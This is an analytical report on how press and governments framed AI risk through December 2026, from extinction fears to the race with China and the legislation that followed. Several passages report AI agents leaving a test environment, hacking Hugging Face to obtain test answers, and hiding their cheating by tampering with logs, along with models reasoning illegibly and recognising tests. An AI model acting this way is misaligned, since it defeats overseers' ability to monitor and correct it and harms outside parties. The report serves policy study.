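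The complaint that stories about superintelligence could distract from pressing issues predates the 2023 coverage. Some experts raised it in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). One humanities scholar thought that books on the subject were easy to talk about because their thought experiments were so vivid, which didn't make them a guide to the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* counters that the bigger a possible catastrophe is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious study. That is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't settle how much news coverage or funding the subject should get.

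Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats from AI, a second read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

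The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms after reading about extinction. Overall, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

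One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests some results will look meaningful by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

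Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry, which is part of why displacement seems plausible. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a committee's time for hearings is more limited than a reader's capacity for worry. An editor's space for stories is similarly limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes and Gilardi grouped harmful uses such as deepfakes with biased algorithms as immediate risks, so they did not test whether fear of hostile users competes with fear of uncontrolled AI.

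In Britain, the distraction complaint may even have helped the framing that focuses on who uses AI. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that fears about human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* lists the committee's near-term security risks as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. People cause nearly all of these deliberately. When Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute a year later, he emphasized crimes like these and dropped bias, one of the present harms that critics in 2023 had wanted governments to address. This doesn't prove that the complaint influenced the change, but "present harms" could clearly mean crime to a security minister and discrimination to a civil rights group.

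### DeepSeek as a national contest

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes it as a high-performance model that cost a small fraction of what OpenAI spent. On January 26 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025), comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

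The next day the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than $500 billion in market value. A report by the news agency AFP, published in Fortune as *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), warned that the model could threaten American dominance of the industry. Milmo, Hawkins and Booth wrote in the Guardian's *US tech stocks in turmoil after Chinese firm unveils AI chatbot* (2025) that the "race for domination" in AI had been "blown wide open", and also used the Sputnik comparison. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) later observed that much of the coverage viewed the story "through a geopolitical lens".

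This was race framing, but the fear was largely commercial. Both news reports opened with falling share prices rather than with what the Chinese government might do with a better chatbot. DeepSeek had published its research so that anyone could build a version of R1. Fortune presented this openness mainly as a threat to the advantage of large American companies, though it could also have prompted stories about criminals adapting the model or about the impossibility of recalling it.

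Some journalists objected to the framing. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, published in the Observer on February 2, Malik (2025) argued that the Sputnik analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, told CJR that DeepSeek's researchers had been discussing technical problems with their American peers on X and seemed proud of a scientific breakthrough. She said readers rarely hear this because Chinese executives avoid English-language reporters, expecting their words to become "part of a US-China story", and because few foreign journalists can get visas to report from China. The framing thus tends to perpetuate itself by discouraging people who could complicate it from talking to reporters.

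There is no good measure of how much of the coverage took this form. Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade publication, counted about 70,000 media mentions worldwide within days. It dated more than 63,000 of them to Sunday, January 26, which seems doubtful because the stock market didn't fall until the next day. It also counted mentions whether or not they were about a race.

### Whether the press led or followed

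Politicians framed AI as a race with China before news coverage did. The NSCAI had described AI as a national competition in 2021, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI two months before R1. President Trump had announced the $500 billion Stargate AI investment program the week before Andreessen's post. When Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", he sounded calmer than many of the headlines, and *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he welcomed faster and cheaper methods. The coverage may have strengthened the race framing in Washington, where the House China committee's AI hearing and the AI Action Plan followed within six months. But Bloomberg Government quoted a lobbyist that week who saw "no signs of easing up" on talk of outpacing adversaries, which suggests that the talk was already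 well established.

The order is less clear for extinction. Press interest rose around 2017 without any visible effect on official documents, which is evidence against the press having much influence on policy. In 2023 reporters and politicians were both reacting to ChatGPT and to the same two open letters. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warned the European Parliament of "the risk of extinction from AI". Bareis and colleagues note that she was echoing the May statement. She could have read it directly rather than learning of it from the press. Politicians also influenced the press. The latest British headline in the Nottingham search, from The Times, was about Rishi Sunak's plans for a summit on "existential" risk.

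In 2023 reporters mostly covered warnings, but from July 2026 they were covering events, including agents escaping their tests and researchers resigning. Individual articles show both framings. The headline of Stokel-Walker's piece on the Hugging Face break-in used the word "hack", which usually implies a human intruder, while the experts in the article argued over whether the models had gone "rogue". The press did not uncover the break-in by itself, since OpenAI published its own account. Federal interest in AI that misbehaves also predated the coverage, since NIST had held its workshop on AI incidents in May. The coverage could still have hastened the October guidance on "control incidents", but officials could also have been reacting to the break-in itself. It would be hard to separate the two influences even with a month-by-month count of articles and speeches.

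## Did the incidents of 2026 bring back concern about uncontrolled systems?

The incidents did bring back concern about uncontrolled systems, at least in what politicians said. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and even more after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September, members of Congress probably talked about uncontrolled AI more than they had in 2023. But by early December, Congress had passed none of the three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Fear of China also persisted. Republican leaders gave it as a reason not to act, and several lawmakers who worried about rogue agents worried about China as well.

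### From the break-in to the resignation

OpenAI's July account established that its models had left a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents. He said that roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter also testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

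Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity professor, had rejected the word "rogue" because the AI did what its testers asked. That fairly describes the hacking, since OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, but nobody asked the agents to hide what they had done. They may have hidden the cheating only to score well. Even so, a system that deceives its testers for that reason is a good example of what people who worry about control have in mind.

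Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about uncontrolled AI at the China committee, responded within the month by introducing a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lieu's office cited the break-in as one reason for this "kill switch". The other was that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut them down. Export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, so officials seem to have stretched a law about who gets technology because they lacked a better way to stop a model.

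Nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 for immediate public hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) complained about Anthropic too, because its models had left a test and hacked another organization in three separate incidents, and the company had taken months to notice. The signers thought these events might be a "canary in the coal mine" for worse ones. They also included a paragraph on unemployment. In 2023, Senator Blumenthal had interpreted Sam Altman's warning about human survival as a fear of unemployment.

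The bigger reaction began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely thought it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his equity in Anthropic to say so. Several current employees supported him publicly, including Evan Hubinger, who had led the company's study of models with hidden backdoors.

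Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to build more powerful models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed. The idea had been circulating since at least July, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

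Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) said Coxon's resignation was the senators' main motive.

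The resignation moved more politicians than the break-in did, which is a little odd because Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, while the break-in showed what AI agents had done. The timing may partly explain this, since Congress did not return from its summer recess until September 14. Officials had also reacted this way in 2023, when they took loss of control seriously largely because eminent scientists did. But the break-in probably made Coxon harder to dismiss. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal cited the incidents in September when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 testing bill. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

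### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On September 30 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The phrase "Rogue AI" presents AI itself as the danger, but the rest of the title could describe a foreign cyberattack. The testimony was divided in much the same way.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the account most purely focused on the AI systems themselves, rather than the people using them. He had worked at OpenAI forecasting the future of AI, resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and now runs a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said the agents knew they were acting outside their task and did so anyway. They had also received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

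If the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked acceptable beforehand, they might also have passed a government test of the same kind, which is a problem for any law that relies on testing. Kokotajlo expected such tests to become less informative as models get better at recognizing them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research was also worried about monitoring. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language partly unintelligible to them. He knew of no reliable technical solution.

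Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described a different danger. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed a human attacker toward the network that ran the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI mainly made familiar attacks faster and easier. A developer's kill switch might help if the developer noticed the misuse, but Gaudette recommended better information sharing and clearer federal contacts for utilities under attack.

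Hawley treated the problem as one of liability. He compared AI agents to any other product and said that if one crashed a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he planned a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The plan addresses both the misuse of AI and the danger from AI itself, and it fits his concerns in 2023, when he mostly wanted to know which corporations controlled AI and how Americans could sue them.

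The law has trouble with uncontrolled systems partly because criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained. A prosecutor can look for intent in a person who tells an agent to break into a bank, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face in July. Ohm therefore asked Congress to consider strict liability, which does not depend on intent or carelessness, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The day before, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's computer-access law. OpenAI acknowledged a serious incident but called the suit "completely without merit".

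Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel brought the discussion back to China. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI and wanted stronger safeguards, but not a pause that China would ignore. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for the same reason. These senators still worried about uncontrolled agents, but they also worried about the consequences of slowing down, so the two framings differed more over remedies than over which danger deserved attention.

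Gallego questioned the premise. He pointed out that China's government severely restricts the internet and social media, so it would be strange for it to let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. This is a good reason to doubt that China would tolerate agents it could not control, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow down, because a government can police what agents do in public while racing to build better ones in private.

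### A president as the guardrail

On September 14 President Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the post.

This is a pure form of the wielder-centric framing, since Trump was saying that the danger disappears when the right person is in charge, and that he was already that person. Even the most hawkish members of the House China committee had wanted some action on the technology, usually export controls on chips, but Trump's answer calls for none. It depends on one man's character and offers no guidance on what to do about AI under the next president.

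It is also a poor answer to the July break-in. The people in charge of the test meant well, but the agents still reportedly roamed the internet for days before anyone noticed. No president, however intelligent, can stop agents without knowing about them and having some technical means of stopping them. Lieu was making this last point when he told CNN that humans have to be able to turn off systems that go rogue.

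Trump could reply that there is no such danger. He also wrote that day that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and listed it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He added that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. The post therefore partly framed AI as a race with China, although the claim about his own intelligence doesn't depend on that framing.

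Speaker Johnson made a more conventional argument, telling CNN on September 13 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, the United States would lose the race to China, which would threaten every American. He wanted lawmakers to meet AI executives instead, and to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies. Unlike Trump, he was arguing about speed and did not have to deny that AI could be dangerous, but his position had much the same effect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17, when the House was about to recess until after the November election.

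### "Neither the US nor China wins"

Ro Khanna of California, who had become the senior Democrat on the House China committee, challenged the race framing in letters to the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. He argued that neither country wins if people lose control of AI, or if a misaligned system sets off a biological, nuclear or economic crisis. If he is right, Johnson's warning about losing the race is incomplete, because winning a race to build an uncontrollable system would leave a country no better off than losing would.

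According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Khanna asked whether the companies were building AI that could improve itself, when they expected to reach AGI or superintelligence, and whether they were developing kill switches. He also asked how they tested their models and whether they would accept independent inspections under a future treaty. A congressional hearing on September 23 had examined whether the United States and China could make a binding, mutually verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. Fifteen months earlier, Mark Beall had suggested only a narrow dialogue with China, and only if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

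The argument is strong, but the plan depends on Chinese cooperation that Khanna did not have. He had asked the three companies to join American ones in slowing down, and none replied by his deadline of September 22. He proposed joint working groups to develop methods of verifying an agreement, which implies that adequate methods do not exist yet. If a treaty lacked verification, Johnson's supporters could fairly object that the United States would slow down while China only claimed to.

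Khanna still treated China as an adversary. The same letters accused the companies of involvement in censorship and human rights abuses, of helping China's military, and of copying American models. He asked the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, for formal assessments of how well the United States could respond if control of an advanced system were lost and of how Xi and his party understood the danger. He also wanted American intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese AI laboratories. At the China committee's hearing in 2025, most members who mentioned uncontrolled AI had treated it as another threat from China, whereas Khanna treated it as a danger to both countries.

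### Doubts about the alarm

Some people in Washington thought the warnings were wrong. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly to spare other committees' staff from learning the subject.

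Another suspicion was that the alarm served the companies. Kokotajlo, who thought the danger was real, pointed out that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed a slower pace without meaningfully slowing down. He wanted the government to make them slow down. He said that in a real slowdown, as opposed to "regulatory capture" (when companies shape rules to suit themselves) or "safetywashing", progress toward automating AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. He estimated that both companies used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested something like 10 percent instead.

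The suspicion gained support on October 16, when Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and he thought it might even make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

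Anthropic's draft is decent evidence that a company can warn about a danger and still want lenient rules, but poor evidence that the danger is invented. Coxon lost money by speaking out, and the break-in brought OpenAI embarrassment, a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. The people angriest about the draft were safety advocates who wanted stricter rules, so their distrust of Anthropic came from taking the danger seriously.

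### What changed in the rules by December

The incidents led to no new federal law on advanced AI. The White House introduced a pre-release review in August, but it was voluntary, and the June order it was based on selected models only by their ability to hack. In September more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to publish the review's terms, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

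The administration went further than Trump's post suggested. On September 29, two weeks after writing that AI needed no guardrail but himself, he hosted AI executives who signed an accord on "layers of controls and audits", which he called "morally binding". In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work under Clayton, the intelligence director. It told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their systems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is further evidence for merger, since an official who usually handles foreign threats was now collecting reports about American software that acted against its developers' instructions.

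In early December the task force added deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by December 31 they would hire outside auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety, and that by the end of January they would have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place. These commitments mostly concern companies' ability to control their own systems. But as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

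California passed binding laws. LaCasse reports that Governor Newsom signed one bill that has a state agency designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models, and another that creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Neither requires a kill switch, which was part of a California bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

In Congress the three main proposals were the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That was a considerable change from June. According to ArcaMax, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would then have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

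Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covered both dangers. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as California's Senate Bill 53 and includes helping someone make a weapon. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

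- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or theft of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted that month, points out that only the second requires harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft. Because no injury was needed, the July break-in was more likely to count under this bill than under California's law. But the break-in probably had little influence on the wording, which resembles a state law from the previous year.

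The bill's safety benchmark was loose. Independent organizations would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A company that expects AI to cure diseases could have used that test to justify a lot of risk. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later revised the bill, and by December her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, was not formally supporting the new version, which set no binding federal safety standards.

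The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Licensing can stop both a model that helps terrorists and a model that deceives its developer, so whether the bill addresses danger from users or from the AI itself depends on what the regulator tests for. But approval before release would not, by itself, have prevented the July agents' escape, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

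Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Under the outline, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Of the three proposals, this one most clearly targets AI that nobody controls.

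The table includes a few narrower bills for comparison. For the FRONTIER Act, it relies on the July definitions.

| Measure | Form | Main target | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review, August | Voluntary | Hostile users | Hacking ability decides which models it covers |
| White House accord and deadlines | Voluntary | Mostly uncontrolled systems | Companies' controls over their own models |
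| Lieu and Moran's kill switch | Bill | Mostly uncontrolled systems | Developers must be able to shut a system down |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program | Bill | Both | Tests for loss of control and for weaponization |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Both | Help with weapons, loss of control and deception |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Either | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Mostly uncontrolled systems | Tests before internal use and limits on pace |
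| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | Uncontrolled systems | Federal tracking of AI that develops AI |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Bill | Mostly hostile users | Companies share information about foreign copying of their models |

On July 23, the day the FRONTIER Act went to committee, Schiff and Representative George Whitesides joined two Republicans in introducing the bill on foreign copying. Schiff's office presented it as a defense against adversaries who use "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Schiff later wrote the MONITOR Act, and Whitesides backed the bill on self-improving AI. Both men seem to worry about foreign adversaries and uncontrolled systems at the same time.

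Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some of them want a special committee on AI with subpoena power. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than lack of attention. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028. Kokotajlo told the senators that he saw about a 50 percent chance of companies automating all of AI research by the end of that year.

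## Why did governments find hostile users easier to act on?

Governments found hostile users easier to act on mainly because they already had agencies, laws and secrecy rules for dealing with enemies. In the United States, rivalry with China also gave officials a reason to act before loss of control entered official language in 2023. Two other explanations are weaker. It was easier to test whether AI helps an attacker than whether it would escape control, but officials often acted before good tests of either existed. The Trump administration's distrust of "safety" explains some American wording in 2025, but not the British decisions or the American documents of 2024.

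### Rivalry with China

If governments found hostile users easier to act on because of rivalry with China, their measures against those users should have begun before the fears of 2023, targeted China in particular, and grown when China seemed to catch up. Countries that compete less with China should also have done less.

The timing of the American chip controls fits this well. On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a technology conference that the country had to rethink its export controls (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Until then it had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but Sullivan said that for technologies such as advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" (reprinted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). Three weeks later BIS,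 the export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and of equipment for making them. These restrictions came before ChatGPT, which was released the following month.

BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justifies the controls entirely by what China would do with the chips. Officials said China used them to build weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. They mentioned autonomous systems that the Chinese military might use, but not the risk that it might lose control of them. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's advisory, reports that officials quoted Sullivan's phrase about the lead at a briefing the next week. The most forceful American measure on AI therefore came from race framing, and it was too early to have displaced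 official concern about loss of control.

The evidence that DeepSeek strengthened the race framing is weaker. Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, and the House China committee's hearing and the AI Action Plan soon followed. But President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and signed a replacement devoted to American "dominance" on January 23, four days before Nvidia's shares fell. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) dates the spread of the race framing to 2022 and finds it in both parties. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, warned in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead", and Biden demanded in his farewell address, five days before R1's release, that America and not China lead in AI.

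Rivalry with China explains much less about Britain, where the government justified its concern mostly by pointing to criminals and terrorists. It doesn't fully explain Washington's concern either. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 framework in which Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues listed terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors" as well as foreign adversaries.

Rivalry between countries does not necessarily make governments ignore uncontrolled AI. China's leaders also describe AI as a contest between countries, yet in 2024 the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards told providers to treat with caution any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The same standard was far more exact about users: a provider must suspend anyone who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. The committee could set exact limits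 for users because bad prompts can be counted, but it could only advise caution about deceptive models.

### How an uplift test produces a number

That contrast suggests a second explanation, that officials act on what they can measure. If so, officials in every country would write their most specific rules about dangers they can test for, since the science is the same everywhere. Better evidence that AI might escape control would also lead to more action to prevent it.

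A test of "uplift" measures how much a model helps someone do something dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The researchers chose tasks to stand in for the dangerous one. There were five, from handling small volumes of liquid to producing a virus, and together they modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence.
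2. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates.
3. They divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the AI.
4. They defined success in advance, gave nobody a protocol to follow, and had assessors judge the results without knowing who had used AI.
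5. They divided the AI group's success rate by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

After eight weeks, four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) had completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but so few people finished that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range around that estimate included no effect.

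A second trial, with models of about the same generation, produced a much more alarming number. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The two trials' results are compatible, since answering questions about a procedure is different from carrying it out by hand. But officials who want to measure the danger can get very different numbers depending on which tasks are tested.

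The dates are a problem for this explanation. Both trials appeared in February 2026, more than two years after Biden's executive order covered models that help non-experts make weapons. Before then, public tests of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and most were very small or short. Governments therefore acted on biological misuse without good measurements, but they had a question that a test could answer, which was enough to write a definition and give an agency a deadline.

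American officials have also relied on numbers that may measure the danger badly. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policy uses the computing power spent on training a model to judge how dangerous it is, although adversaries can build weapons from specialized systems that run on widely available hardware. This policy is good evidence that governments like things they can count, but weaker evidence that counting favors action against hostile users over action against AI itself, because California also uses a computing threshold to decide which developers must report a loss of control.

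### Why a tendency is harder to test

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of why loss of control was harder to measure. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote it, so they were criticizing work in a field their own employer was responsible for. The paper distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. An uplift test measures a capability, and participants can ask the model for help. To measure a propensity, researchers have to find out what a model does without being told to. But the models they were studying did nothing without an input, and the input might suggest the behavior.

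Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videos of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs that impressed them. Something similar can happen with AI. In one study, models did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge after researchers had told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model that wavers between shutting itself down and finishing its task might waver in the same way between two desserts, which would not be seen as a threat. They thought the danger was possible and serious, so they wanted better experiments.

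*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. The review assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole subject, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. It rated six properties "weakly plausible", a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The evidence on whether models could copy themselves was contradictory, and the evidence on whether they understand their own situation leaned against it. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use.

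Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They also point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviors may be irresponsible. A laboratory can let novices grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, but it has no equally safe way to find out whether a model would escape permanently.

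Difficulty of measurement was an obstacle, but it can't explain why governments with the same evidence made different choices. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while CAISI, the American center, focuses on weapons and cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left autonomy out of CAISI's tasks two months after Britain's institute published its self-replication tests. By then, self-replication was already fairly easy to score.

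### Agencies that already had enemies

The third explanation is that governments act fastest where an agency already has a law, a staff and a way to keep secrets. If this is right, a danger that belongs to no agency will have to wait, and the agency that eventually takes it on will treat it like the dangers it already knows.

The chip controls are a good example. BIS issued them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Some took effect the same day and the rest within two weeks, and the public could comment afterwards. BIS already had a licensing system, inspectors and lists of suspect buyers, and it added 31 names to one of them in the same announcement. It could also set precise rules. For example, it would normally refuse a license for equipment going to a Chinese-owned factory that made advanced processors of 16 nanometers or below.

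The same department was much slower to make AI developers report their training plans and safety tests. Its permanent rule was still unfinished when Trump revoked Biden's order, almost 15 months after Biden signed it. The comparison is imperfect because the reporting rule applied to American companies and covered misuse as well as loss of control. Still, it shows how much time a government saves when it has done something similar before.

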